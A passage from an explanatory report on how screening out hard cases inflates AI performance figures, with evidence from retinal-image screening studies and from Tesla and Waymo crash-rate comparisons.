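Scoring even 50 excluded requests narrows a 20-point range to less than 6 points. The auditor needs a larger sample when the operator excludes a larger share of requests. If the filter removed 80% of requests instead of 20%, the auditor would have to score 6,400 excluded requests instead of 400 to keep the margin at ±1 point.

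The sample has to be random, and the auditor has to account for every case in it. If 40 of the 400 cases can't be scored, the auditor applies the worst-case approach to those 40, which adds a range of 2 points to the full rate. Dropping them would screen the cases again. It also helps to mix excluded requests with served ones and not tell the people marking the answers which are which, because they may otherwise expect the excluded ones to go badly.

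A success rate can look acceptable even if a few of the failures are disastrous. If an auditor finds no disasters among 400 excluded requests, the true disaster rate could still be about 0.75%, or 15 of the 2,000. The auditor can sample more heavily where failures would be worst. Suppose 500 of the excluded requests concern dangerous drugs, and the auditor scores 200 of these and 200 of the other 1,500. If the system gets 31% of the first group right and 63% of the second, the success rate on excluded requests is 0.25 × 31% + 0.75 × 63%, or 55%. Pooling the 400 results without weighting them would give 47%.

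Mansouri tested a more elaborate version of targeted sampling on past loans whose repayment was known. He hid some of the outcomes and looked at the average size of a model's largest errors. The uncertainty about this average depends on how much each hidden outcome could vary and how much that would change the loss. He then revealed about 16% of the hidden outcomes, choosing those that removed the most uncertainty for their cost. This removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty, compared with 16% when the same share was revealed at random. The calculation assumes the audit's findings are exact, so a real audit would reduce uncertainty somewhat less. It also concerns the worst errors at a fixed threshold, so someone estimating an ordinary success rate shouldn't expect the same advantage.

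### Running the tests without harm

An auditor can replay stored inputs through the model. This suits tasks where the file contains the whole case, such as reading a photograph or summarising a document. Replay takes little work, and the auditor can repeat it whenever the operator changes the model. The results will overstate the new model's reliability if it learned from old files that included the staff's answers, and may understate it if the file omits something staff could see at the time, such as the customer's account.

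In a shadow run, the system works on excluded cases as they arrive, while staff handle them as usual and nobody uses its output. The system receives current information, which replay may not provide. Shadow runs suit a prescription system, where a doctor can later compare the AI's recommendation with what the patient needed.

Both methods fail when an agent's actions change what happens next. If the agent asks a customer for an order number, it gets no reply, because the customer is talking to someone else. The auditor also has to stop the agent from issuing real refunds, and so can't test what it would do after a refund. With a copy of the company's database and a simulated customer, the auditor can test some of these steps, but the result then also depends on how realistic the simulation is.

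Random admission avoids this problem by letting some excluded cases through. Stripe, a payments company, blocks card payments that its software rates as likely to be fraudulent. In its documentation, Stripe tells businesses that they can't know which blocked payments would have been fraudulent. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat describes adding randomness to live systems of this kind so that the company can evaluate them correctly. If a company allows a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise block, each allowed payment represents 20 of them.

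Lenders have tested excluded cases directly, under human supervision. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) reports an experiment in South Africa that randomly "unrejected" some applicants a lender had turned down. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a lender near Manila that used a scoring model to separate good applicants from bad ones and approved those in between with a set probability.

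Limiting the risk in this way also limits what the lender learns. *Expanding Credit Access* covered only marginal rejected applications, so its results are weak evidence about people the lender would never consider. Suppose an AI operator admits a sample from only the milder half of its 2,000 excluded requests and finds that the system succeeds on 75% of that half. The success rate across all requests could still be anywhere from 83.5% to 93.5%, because the other 1,000 remain untested.

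If staff supervise the AI and correct its mistakes before they take effect, the outcome reflects both the AI and the staff, so the operator should also record the AI's original proposals. D'Amour discusses trials that randomly assign whether people receive AI advice but leave every decision to them. Such a trial can measure exactly how much the advice improves their decisions, but it gives only a range for how the AI would do alone. The range is needed because outcomes are unknown for cases that people refused and the AI would have accepted. If people refuse 20% of loan applications and the AI would approve a quarter of those, the outcome is unknown for only 5% of applications.

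None of these methods works well if nobody knows the right answer. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about predicting recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors stop treatment and the patient dies, no one can know whether the patient would have recovered. The researchers score predictions the ordinary way where the outcome is certain and against experts' guesses where it isn't. An audit that relies on such guesses measures agreement with experts, who may share the same mistaken beliefs.

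An audit also describes the cases people bring while the present filter is in place. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that deploying a policy may change what people do later. If a customer-service agent starts to handle refund disputes, customers may bring more of them or word them differently. The operator would then need a new sample.

### Whether the tests are pointless or unsafe

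Testing a system on excluded cases is usually useful even if the operator excluded them because the system is unsuited to them. An operator could reasonably skip these tests if it will never widen its service, no unsuitable case ever gets past the filter, and nobody reads the success rate on accepted cases as a claim about all cases. Few operators can promise all three. Lift inspectors similarly test brakes with more than the permitted load, using weights instead of passengers.

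Testing excluded cases also shows how well the filter works. In the running example, staff spend time on 1,100 requests that the system would have handled correctly. In South Africa, the loans to rejected applicants appear to have been profitable, and the borrowers were more likely to have work and less likely to go hungry than applicants who stayed rejected. The lender could not have learned from its existing loans that it was turning away customers it should have wanted.

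The worry about safety applies mainly to random admission. Replay and shadow runs don't affect how anyone is treated, but they expose personal data to another system, which some users may not have agreed to. Random admission makes sense when a mistake is small or easy to reverse, as with a film recommendation or a draft that a person checks before sending. It would be wrong to let an untested system prescribe injectable drugs unsupervised just to measure how often it fails. If random admission is too dangerous and replay and shadow runs can't show how often the system would fail, the operator should publish the worst-case range and leave those cases to people.

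## Are excluded cases harder? Evidence from medical imaging

Researchers in medical imaging have often scored a system on the cases its filter would remove, which few AI operators do. Software can grade a blurred photograph even if no doctor would rely on the grade, and a doctor can then examine the patient to check it. Most of this work concerns eye disease, especially diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Clinics screen people with diabetes by photographing the retina, and AI systems now grade many of the photographs.

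AI systems that read medical images usually do worse on the images that a filter would exclude, sometimes much worse. The extra errors may be missed disease in one study and false alarms in another. In one small study, however, the system was right slightly more often on the excluded images than on the rest.

### What makes an image ungradable

An ungradable image is too poor to support a diagnosis. The patient may have blinked or have small pupils, the camera lens may be dirty, or a cataract (a clouded lens in the eye) may block the view. Li, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning from “passive feeding” to “selective eating” of real-world data*, called an image poor if something hid more than a third of the retina. They also rejected it if they couldn't make out the blood vessels around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, or in the macula, the area of sharpest vision.

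Software, photographers and specialists all decide which images to reject, and they often disagree. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which the software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern at an Indian health centre, where human graders rejected 50 of 686 eyes and the software rejected only four.

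Specialists differ among themselves too. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that the share of images readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27% in an urban programme. The photographer's skill also matters. At a German hospital, the software rejected 46.9% of a medical student's images on the first day and none on the fourth.

The share of patients who can be assessed can vary widely with who or what assesses them. *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care* (Camacho-García-Formentí, Baylón-Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of software on 435 patients at a specialist eye hospital in Mexico City. The software measured the cup-to-disc ratio, which doctors use to look for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. It accepted images from 61.6% of patients. Three ophthalmologists working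 from the same photographs could measure the ratio in 78.6%, and trainee doctors who saw the patients in person recorded it for 95.4%.

### Accuracy on good and poor images

Li, Guo and colleagues built a filter to remove poor-quality images and tested existing diagnostic systems with and without it. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows their results at one Chinese hospital for a system that detects optic nerve damage from glaucoma. The numbers of cases found are calculated from the published percentages.

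| | Good images | Poor images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,290 | 242 | 1,532 |
| Images with glaucoma damage | 258 | 67 | 325 |
| Of these, found by the system | 253 | 35 | 288 |
| Sensitivity | 98.1% | 52.2% | 88.6% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| AUC | 0.988 | 0.810 | 0.964 |

The system gave the right answer for about 97% of good images and 94% of all images, so excluding poor images inflates overall accuracy by less than three points. But it cuts the share of disease cases the system missed by a factor of six, from 11.4% to 1.9%. Poor images made up 16% of the total and contained 32 of the 37 missed cases.

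The filter made a difference in all five tests that Li, Guo and colleagues ran on three systems at two hospitals. The largest drop was for a system that detects thin patches and tears in the retina. Its AUC was 0.990 on good images and 0.635 on poor ones, not far above guessing. However, the researchers had developed these systems on good images, and a system also trained on poor ones might show a smaller drop.

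Some image defects reduce accuracy more than others. In *DeepMonitoring*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested their software for sorting smartphone photographs of the cornea, the clear front of the eye, into three groups: keratitis (inflammation of the cornea), other abnormalities and normal corneas. Its AUC for keratitis was 0.973 on high-quality images and 0.849 on low-quality ones. For normal corneas, the AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.644. The software correctly classified 68.3% of overexposed images but only 40.0% of those in which the eyelids covered part of the cornea. Guessing would have given 33%, because the test used equal numbers of images from each group.

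Equal numbers are good for comparing defects, but they don't show how the software would do on the photographs people usually take, many of which could be poor. In two further sets, used to test the quality filter on other brands of phone, only 29% and 16% of the photographs were of high quality, so a filter would have removed most of them.

In Mexico City, insufficient images mainly increased false alarms. Camacho-García-Formentí and colleagues reran their software without its quality check and compared its glaucoma results with the three ophthalmologists' measurements. The software was right for 86.5% of patients with sufficient images and 76.7% of those without, or 83.3% overall. Sensitivity was about 67% in both groups, but specificity was 91.0% for patients with sufficient images and 80.3% for those without.

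Those results cover only the patients whose photographs the ophthalmologists could measure. For the other fifth, the researchers had just the trainees' measurements to compare with the software's. The correlation between the two was 0.378, versus 0.537 for patients with sufficient images. This suggests the software made larger errors on the worst photographs, although the trainees' measurements weren't very accurate either.

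A better design gives every patient a second, more thorough examination, so that the reference result doesn't depend on a poor photograph. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, did this with 183 patients from ten Danish general practices. Staff photographed their eyes and ran the software. An average of six weeks later, the patients went to an eye clinic, which dilated their pupils and took new photographs for two ophthalmologists to grade. The software flagged none of the practices' images as poor, but 18.6% were judged ungradable by at least one of two human quality controllers.

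| | Images kept | Images rejected | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes found | 12 of 15 (80%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 14 of 19 (73.7%) |
| Healthy eyes cleared | 230 of 259 | 56 of 58 | 286 of 317 |
| Right overall | 242 of 274 (88.3%) | 58 of 62 (93.5%) | 300 of 336 (89.3%) |

Removing the poor images raised sensitivity from 73.7% to 80% and changed specificity from about 90% to 89%. The rise in sensitivity is weak evidence because it depends on only four diseased eyes with poor images, of which the software detected two. If it had detected all four, sensitivity would have been 84% with every image included, and removing the poor ones would have lowered it to 80%. The confidence intervals for sensitivity are also wide, at about 51% to 88% with all images and 52% to 96% without the poor ones.

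Overall accuracy was one point lower after filtering, so inflation was negative. The software may still miss disease in poor photographs, because it counts red spots on the retina and a blurred photograph may show none. It scored 93.5% on the 62 rejected images, but 58 of them showed healthy eyes, so a program that called all 62 healthy would have scored the same. When disease is rare, overall accuracy can hide the failures that matter most, so researchers should compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

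Krogh and colleagues also left out images on which the two ophthalmologists disagreed about whether the eye was diseased. They acknowledge that this may have made the software look more accurate. Borderline cases are probably harder for software too, so even the figures for "all images" are likely somewhat inflated.

### Whether the excluded patients are sicker

A filter meant only to remove bad photographs can also exclude sicker patients, because some eye diseases degrade the image. In the Mexican study, the trainees diagnosed retinal detachment, which can cause blindness if not treated promptly, in 10.0% of patients without a usable reference measurement and 1.2% of the rest. They diagnosed bleeding inside the eye in 7.5% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. The differences were smaller for common conditions such as cataract (9.2% and 7.2%).

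The excluded patients may also be more likely to have the disease the system is meant to detect. Li, Guo and colleagues found glaucoma damage in about 28% of poor-quality images and 20% of good ones, so their filter removed 16% of the images but 21% of the glaucoma cases. At their second hospital, deposits on the retina appeared in 24.6% of poor-quality images and 7.2% of good ones.

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 patients at the German hospital, which specialises in diabetes. Staff could not get a full set of images from 10.5% of patients, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. Of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% lacked a full set. The mean age was 46 among patients the software could grade, and 61 and 64 in the two excluded groups.

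*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,589 adults enrolled at a general outpatient clinic in Liberia. The study excluded 232 of them because eye conditions, mostly dense cataracts, made usable photographs impossible. Another 159 had no gradable eye. These 159 included 35% of the remaining patients with known diabetes, who most needed screening, but only about 10% of those without.

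The software found 10 of the 11 patients with retinopathy serious enough to refer, a sensitivity of 90.9%, but that figure covers only the three-quarters of adults with at least one gradable eye. A later clinic examination found one more case in a patient whose images had been ungradable, and there may have been others. If serious retinopathy was as common among the 28 known diabetics without a gradable eye as among the 52 with one, about four of the 28 would have had it.

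Other evidence suggests that patients with ungradable images are not always more likely to have the target disease. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* covers 799 patients in an American screening programme whose images were ungradable and who had a full eye examination within a year. Sight-threatening diabetic eye disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients, though milder disease may have been. Small pupils and cataracts become more common with age, so many photographs fail for reasons unrelated to diabetes. However, patients who return for an examination may differ from those who don't.

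*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* gives later results for 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable images again. The share with retinopathy was therefore between 10% and 38%. People with ungradable images were older than the rest but had better control of their blood sugar, so it is hard to guess where in this range the true figure lies.

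In the Danish study, disease was almost equally common in the rejected images (4 of 62, or 6.5%) and the others (15 of 274, or 5.5%). Excluded patients are often in worse health, but whether they are more likely to have the target disease seems to depend on the disease and the clinic. Unlike early retinopathy, severe bleeding or a detached retina can itself make an image unreadable.

### The argument for leaving ungradable images out

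In *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, Uy, Fielding and colleagues (2023) pooled prospective studies and left out ungradable images. They argue that including these images could misrepresent the AI system's performance and make the results difficult to interpret. Their pooled sensitivity was 95.33% and specificity 92.01%, based on 45,785 patients.

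Excluding ungradable photographs is reasonable in a study of how well software reads photographs. A photograph that shows only a cataract contains no information about the retina, so an error on it reflects the camera and the patient more than the software. The reference results in these studies also came from people grading the same photographs, so an image they couldn't grade had no reference answer to compare with the software's.

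Counting ungradable images can produce misleading figures too. Hunfeld and colleagues compared the software's grades with a full examination by an ophthalmologist. The two matched exactly for 54.2% of the patients the software graded. Counting every ungraded patient as a mismatch, much as the intention-to-diagnose rule does, lowered the figure to 34.2%. But when they compared the software with ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs, including the ungradable ones raised agreement from 51.4% to 60.5%, probably because the software and the ophthalmologists often agreed that an image was unusable, which counted as a match.

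Neither 34.2% nor 60.5% is the full rate, because the software gave no diagnosis for the images it rejected. It is better to report failures beside accuracy. Uy and colleagues cite British guidelines that do this, which call for a sensitivity of at least 80%, a specificity of at least 95% and technical failures in no more than 5% of cases. By the inflation identity, excluding at most 5% of cases can't inflate overall accuracy by more than five points. It could inflate sensitivity by more if the excluded patients are sicker.

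Some programmes exclude so few images that the exclusions hardly matter. In *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, 99.8% of images were gradable. In three of the studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed, between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable. At the upper end of that range, readers need to know what happened to the patients left out.

Published studies often don't report enough to show whether excluded images are harder for the AI. *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images* (Zhelev, Peters and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 43 studies. Of these, 32 gave some data on ungradable images, but too inconsistently to summarise. The review names the removal of technical failures from the analysis as one of the main sources of bias. Sometimes researchers have the AI's grades for such images and still don't use them. *Real-world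 evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues, 2023), a study in Dominica, obtained an AI grade for every image, whatever its quality, but left out patients when the person grading images on site had called both eyes ungradable.

### What happens to the excluded patients

The first remedy for an unusable image is usually to take another. In Liberia, staff made up to two more attempts when the software rejected an image. Eye drops that widen the pupil also help. Tran and colleagues describe an American study in which clinics without specialist eye staff got usable images from 90% of patients at the first attempt, and from 97% when they could use drops if needed.

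Staff may not retake a poor photograph if they trust the software to flag it. Staff at the Danish practices had heard that the software would detect poor images, and some relied on it instead of checking for themselves. The camera displayed each photograph for only two seconds, and staff had to reopen it to look more closely.

Patients whose retaken images are also rejected usually need to see an eye specialist, which can add a lot of work. In the study where the software rejected 36% of images, it would have referred 41% of images, compared with 24% for the ophthalmologist. Tran and colleagues describe an early trial at nine Thai clinics in which specialists thought only 64% of the images the software referred needed referral, partly because it called too many images ungradable.

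Much of this workload comes from photography rather than AI. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* describes an American programme in which people read all the images. Poor image quality accounted for 3,383 of its 5,709 referrals, more than twice as many as diabetic eye disease. Drops can reduce the workload. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* treated every ungradable image as a reason for referral. With drops, one doctor's specificity rose from 70.4% to 89.2%, while sensitivity fell only from 82.7% to 79.3%.

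If the system graded the 242 poor images in the glaucoma example, it would flag 52, and 35 of those would be real cases. Referring all 242 patients instead would take 190 more appointments and find the other 32 cases, about one for every six extra appointments. The extra appointments seem worthwhile for a disease that can cause permanent blindness, but a clinic with few specialists may not be able to offer them.

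Referral protects only the patients who attend. Of the 739 people referred for various reasons in Liberia, 218 (29.5%) had the examination. In *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, an Australian study, Scheetz, Koca and colleagues (2021) referred 28 people, nine of them because of ungradable images. They could reach only 15 of the 28 afterwards, and nine of those had seen an eye specialist. Most of the other six said they had forgotten or had no time.

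AI screening may improve attendance at follow-up appointments by giving patients their results on the spot. Tran and colleagues cite an American clinic where 55% of the patients whom the AI referred attended within a year, compared with 19% of earlier patients. But it isn't clear that this helps people with ungradable images, who leave without a diagnosis and may see less reason to attend. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* pooled studies of attendance and found that they lacked data on ungradable images, so the number of these patients who dropped out is unknown. If only 29.5% of the patients with poor images in the glaucoma example attended their appointments, about 47 of the 67 with glaucoma damage would go unexamined, and the system's sensitivity on good images would still be 98.1%.

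## Does adjustment change the verdict? Evidence from driving records

Researchers cannot repeat a car journey in the same traffic with a different driver, so to compare automated cars with people they have to correct the crash records for differences in where and when each group drives. These corrections removed most of the apparent safety advantage of Tesla's Autopilot but increased that of Waymo's driverless taxis.

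In driving, each case is a mile, the served cases are the miles the automation drives, and the failures are crashes. Screening out difficult miles therefore makes the system's crash rate look too low.

### Tesla's Autopilot reports

Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes. One figure covered cars with Autopilot on, and another covered cars with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla counted a crash if an airbag or another active restraint went off.

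*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) compared the two groups over the 11 quarters from July 2018 to March 2021. On average, the crash rate was 43% lower with Autopilot. But for most of this time Tesla recommended Autopilot only for freeways, where people crash less often per mile than on other roads.

Tesla didn't publish mileage by type of road, so Goodall took it from an MIT study that recorded the driving of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Drivers did 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with a speed limit of at least 55 mph, compared with about 30% of the miles they drove themselves. Goodall took the crash rates from a national study of 3,500 drivers, which found 386 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, or 2.01 times as many.

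The correction can be done in four steps.

1. Set the crash rate on fast roads to 1 and the rate on ordinary roads to 2.01.
2. Autopilot's mix of roads then gives an expected rate of 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07.
3. The mix for manual driving gives 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71.
4. Autopilot's reported rate was 0.57 times the manual rate. Allowing for the roads gives 0.57 × 1.71 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 0.91.

Autopilot's advantage therefore shrinks to about 9%, or 10% with Goodall's method of correcting each quarter separately and then averaging. The roads alone would have made its crash rate 37% lower than the manual rate.

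The corrected results also vary widely from quarter to quarter. Autopilot's crash rate was 32% lower than the manual rate in the first quarter of 2020, but 9% higher in the quarter before. Tesla published neither the number of crashes nor the total mileage, so outsiders can't tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

Goodall's second correction was for age, because Tesla owners are concentrated between 50 and 70, and people of that age crash less than the youngest and oldest drivers. The correction raised the reported crash rates by about 11%, but it applies equally to Autopilot and manual driving, so it matters only for comparisons between Teslas and the general public.

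### How much depends on one ratio

Goodall assumes that the 2.01 ratio, which comes from people driving many makes of car, also holds for Autopilot. The ratio varies a lot with the kind of crash. In the same national study, airbags went off slightly more often on freeways (29 times per 100 million miles) than elsewhere (26 times). Those two rates come from only about ten crashes, so Goodall had good reason not to use them. But Tesla's rates, between 21 and 63 per 100 million miles, are much closer to the national airbag rate than to the rate of 668 crashes per 100 million miles in the broader category that the 2.01 ratio comes from.

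Other sources give higher ratios. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* puts the fatal crash rate on surface streets at 2.3 times the freeway rate in the 50 most populous American urban areas. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) calculated a ratio of 2.97 from baseline figures Tesla published in November 2025. The table repeats the four steps with each ratio.

| Crashes used for the ratio | Ordinary roads ÷ fast roads | Autopilot's corrected crash rate |
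|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes, national study | 0.90 | 47% lower than manual |
| Severe crashes, national study | 1.83 | 15% lower |
| Severe and police-reportable crashes (Goodall's choice) | 2.01 | 9% lower |
| Fatal crashes, 50 urban areas | 2.3 | About the same |
| Major collisions, Tesla's 2025 baseline | 2.97 | 19% higher |

Autopilot may have helped a little, made no difference or done some harm. The only ratio that still supports the original 43% is based on about ten crashes. The last row doesn't show that Autopilot was dangerous, because Tesla's definition of a highway differs from the 55 mph rule and the figures are several years newer.

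Correcting for the type of road doesn't account for when the system is in use on that road. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, and both are riskier than staying in lane. Some driver-assistance features don't work in rain or snow. Even the 10% figure may therefore be too favorable to Autopilot.

### Tesla's newer figures

Tesla's current system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also works on city streets, still under the driver's supervision. In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer described a car on FSD as ten times safer. That November, Tesla removed Autopilot from the statistics and began to report highways and other roads separately. Its headline claim fell to seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. The revision addressed part of the problem Goodall had described, since Autopilot's freeway miles had made the combined record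 look safer.

Tesla compares its cars running on FSD with the average American vehicle and with Teslas that people drive themselves. It calls the second the "most direct and statistically valid comparison" because all the cars belong to the same fleet and report crashes in the same way. By Koopman's figures, Teslas on FSD covered 8.9 million miles per major collision, compared with 5 million for Teslas that people drove with active safety features and 1.5 million for the US average. FSD's advantage is nearly sixfold over the average vehicle but only 1.8-fold over the Teslas that people drove.

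Reuters examined the comparison with the US average in May 2026 and found several faults. The largest is that Tesla counts crashes in which its airbags went off, but the federal figure covers all crashes that led to a tow. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former government statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and the tenfold advantage fell to about threefold. If the same factor applied to the revised claim, its sevenfold advantage would fall to a little over twofold.

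Tesla says in its published method that tow-away crashes are the closest match to its own major collisions among the federal sources it considered. That's a weak defence, because the same data also record whether airbags went off.

Reuters also notes that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8. Newer cars of most makes have safety features that older ones lack. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at the time or within the five seconds before. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes that happen up to 30 seconds after a driver switches such a system off.

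### Filtering and the other faults

These faults are easy to confuse with filtering. The table shows which of them also affect Tesla's preferred comparison.

| Problem | FSD against the US average | FSD against manual driving in Teslas |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag crashes set against tow-aways | Favours FSD, about threefold | No effect |
| Newer cars | Favours FSD | Little effect |
| Five-second window | Favours FSD | Favours FSD |
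| Crashes that people don't report to the police | Counts against FSD | No effect |
| Drivers choose when to use FSD | Favours FSD | Favours FSD |

Tesla is right that comparing its own cars removes most of the difficulties, but the five-second window is still a problem and may distort both totals. If a driver switches FSD off and crashes ten seconds later, the crash is left out of the FSD total and presumably added to the manual one. Tesla could fix this by recounting its records with a 30-second window.

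Recounting the same driving records can't remove the effect of drivers' choices about when to use driver assistance. Reuters cites research that motorists often avoid it in complicated traffic because it feels unsafe. Koopman calls the resulting problem "easy miles" and gives the example of sun glare, which reportedly makes Tesla's FSD switch off and is also dangerous for human drivers. Drivers also have plenty of room to be selective about when they use FSD. It had covered 6.4 billion miles in total by November 2025, while Americans drive more than 30 billion miles manually in Teslas every year, so FSD probably accounts for less than a fifth of Tesla miles.

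Moderate selection could explain the whole 1.8-fold advantage. Suppose difficult miles carry five times the crash risk of easy ones and make up 5% of FSD miles but 28% of manual miles. The manual crash rate would then be 1.8 times the FSD rate even if FSD never prevented a crash. Nobody outside Tesla knows the real shares. Koopman thinks a fair comparison might or might not show that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving, and that the published figures support no useful conclusion.

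Tesla's statement that the benefit is "clear and undeniable" is therefore too strong, even for the comparison the company prefers. Tesla could test the claim by matching FSD miles with manual miles on the same stretch of road, at the same hour and in the same weather. A better test would be to give FSD to a random group of owners and count all their crashes, whether or not they had switched it on. As in an intention-to-treat analysis, drivers' choices about when to use FSD would then not bias the result.

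In June 2026, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to investigate. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) lists four faults in Tesla's statistics: the comparison of unlike crashes, the newer cars, the five-second window, and the possibility that a severe crash destroys the equipment that would have reported it. The list doesn't include drivers' choice of when to use FSD, which would remain a problem even if Tesla corrected the other four.

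The senators' remedies would still help with this problem. NHTSA collects crash reports but doesn't require companies to say how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. In their letter, the senators ask the agency to make companies report mileage, road type and operating conditions, which an analyst would need to correct for easy miles. They gave NHTSA until 6 July to answer their questions about Tesla.

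### Waymo's harder miles

Waymo's taxis have no driver who can take over when the traffic gets difficult, but the company still screens their trips by choosing the cities, types of road and weather in which the cars run. Within those limits, passengers decide where the cars go, and they often want to go to busy districts late at night. People crash more often in those conditions, so the average human crash rate understates how often human drivers would crash on the same trips and is too harsh a standard for Waymo.

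Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, corrected for place. They divided each area into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and worked out the rate at which people crash in each cell. They then averaged these rates, giving each cell a weight equal to its share of Waymo's miles:

adjusted human rate = sum over cells of (Waymo's share of miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell).

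The adjustment applies people's results to the system's mix of cases, which reverses the roles in the reweighting formula from transportability. In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, or by 38%. The table gives the adjusted human rate as a multiple of the unadjusted one.

| Outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
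|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployment | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

The adjustment raised the human crash rate in San Francisco by between 10% and 47%. The figures for deaths are uncertain because there were few deaths, and in Los Angeles matching for location made no clear difference to the rate of the most serious crashes.

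Waymo's filter used to have the opposite effect. Its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, where people crash less than in the rest of the city, and the multiple was below 1. It rose above 1 as the company expanded towards the north-east. In the Phoenix area, the multiple was 1.01 for an early fleet that stayed in the suburb of Chandler and 1.14 for the later fleet, which also served the city centre. An operator that opens in easy areas and compares its record with a city-wide average will look better than it should. As its service area changes, a correction calculated one year may be wrong the next.

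Chen and colleagues could correct for time of day only in San Francisco, and they could not correct for place at the same time. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles there between 6:30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Adjusting for this difference in hours changed the human rate by between −2% and +16%, depending on the outcome.

A later Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), combined the two corrections, using hourly traffic data for four counties and 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Between midnight and 4 am at weekends, people crashed at 2.67 to 6.23 times their average rate. People who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo would crash at 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall human rate.

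| Outcome | Waymo's reduction after matching place and time | 95% confidence interval | Approximate reduction without matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% | 69% to 75% |
| Airbag deployment | 86% | 80% to 93% | 76% to 80% |
| Serious injury or death | 90% | 78% to 100% | 83% to 86% |

The last column is calculated backwards from the matched reductions, using the full range of 1.41 to 1.71 for each outcome. Waymo has far fewer crashes than human drivers with or without the correction, but the correction removed most of Autopilot's advantage.

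Waymo also publishes running totals on its website. Over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These figures adjust for place but not for time of day.

### What the human rate includes

Waymo's staff wrote both studies, and the company benefits from a higher estimate of the human crash rate. The corrections are still worth taking seriously, because their direction is plausible and Waymo publishes the mileage and the list of crashes behind its website totals. But readers should check which differences the company has corrected for and which it hasn't.

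The human rate still includes old cars, for example, while Waymo's fleet is new, so Waymo's figures have a milder version of the fault that Reuters found in Tesla's. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the status quo, which is fair if a Waymo ride replaces an average car journey.

Drunk and tired drivers are a harder problem. They are one reason people crash so much more at night, and software doesn't get drunk or tired. Part of the 1.41 to 1.71 therefore reflects who is driving at 2 am rather than how difficult the driving is. The matched figure is right for a city that wants to know how many crashes Waymo's cars avoid. A sober person deciding whether to drive home or take a Waymo should expect a smaller benefit.

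### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. Those include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 22% of the crashes, including those they were unsure about.

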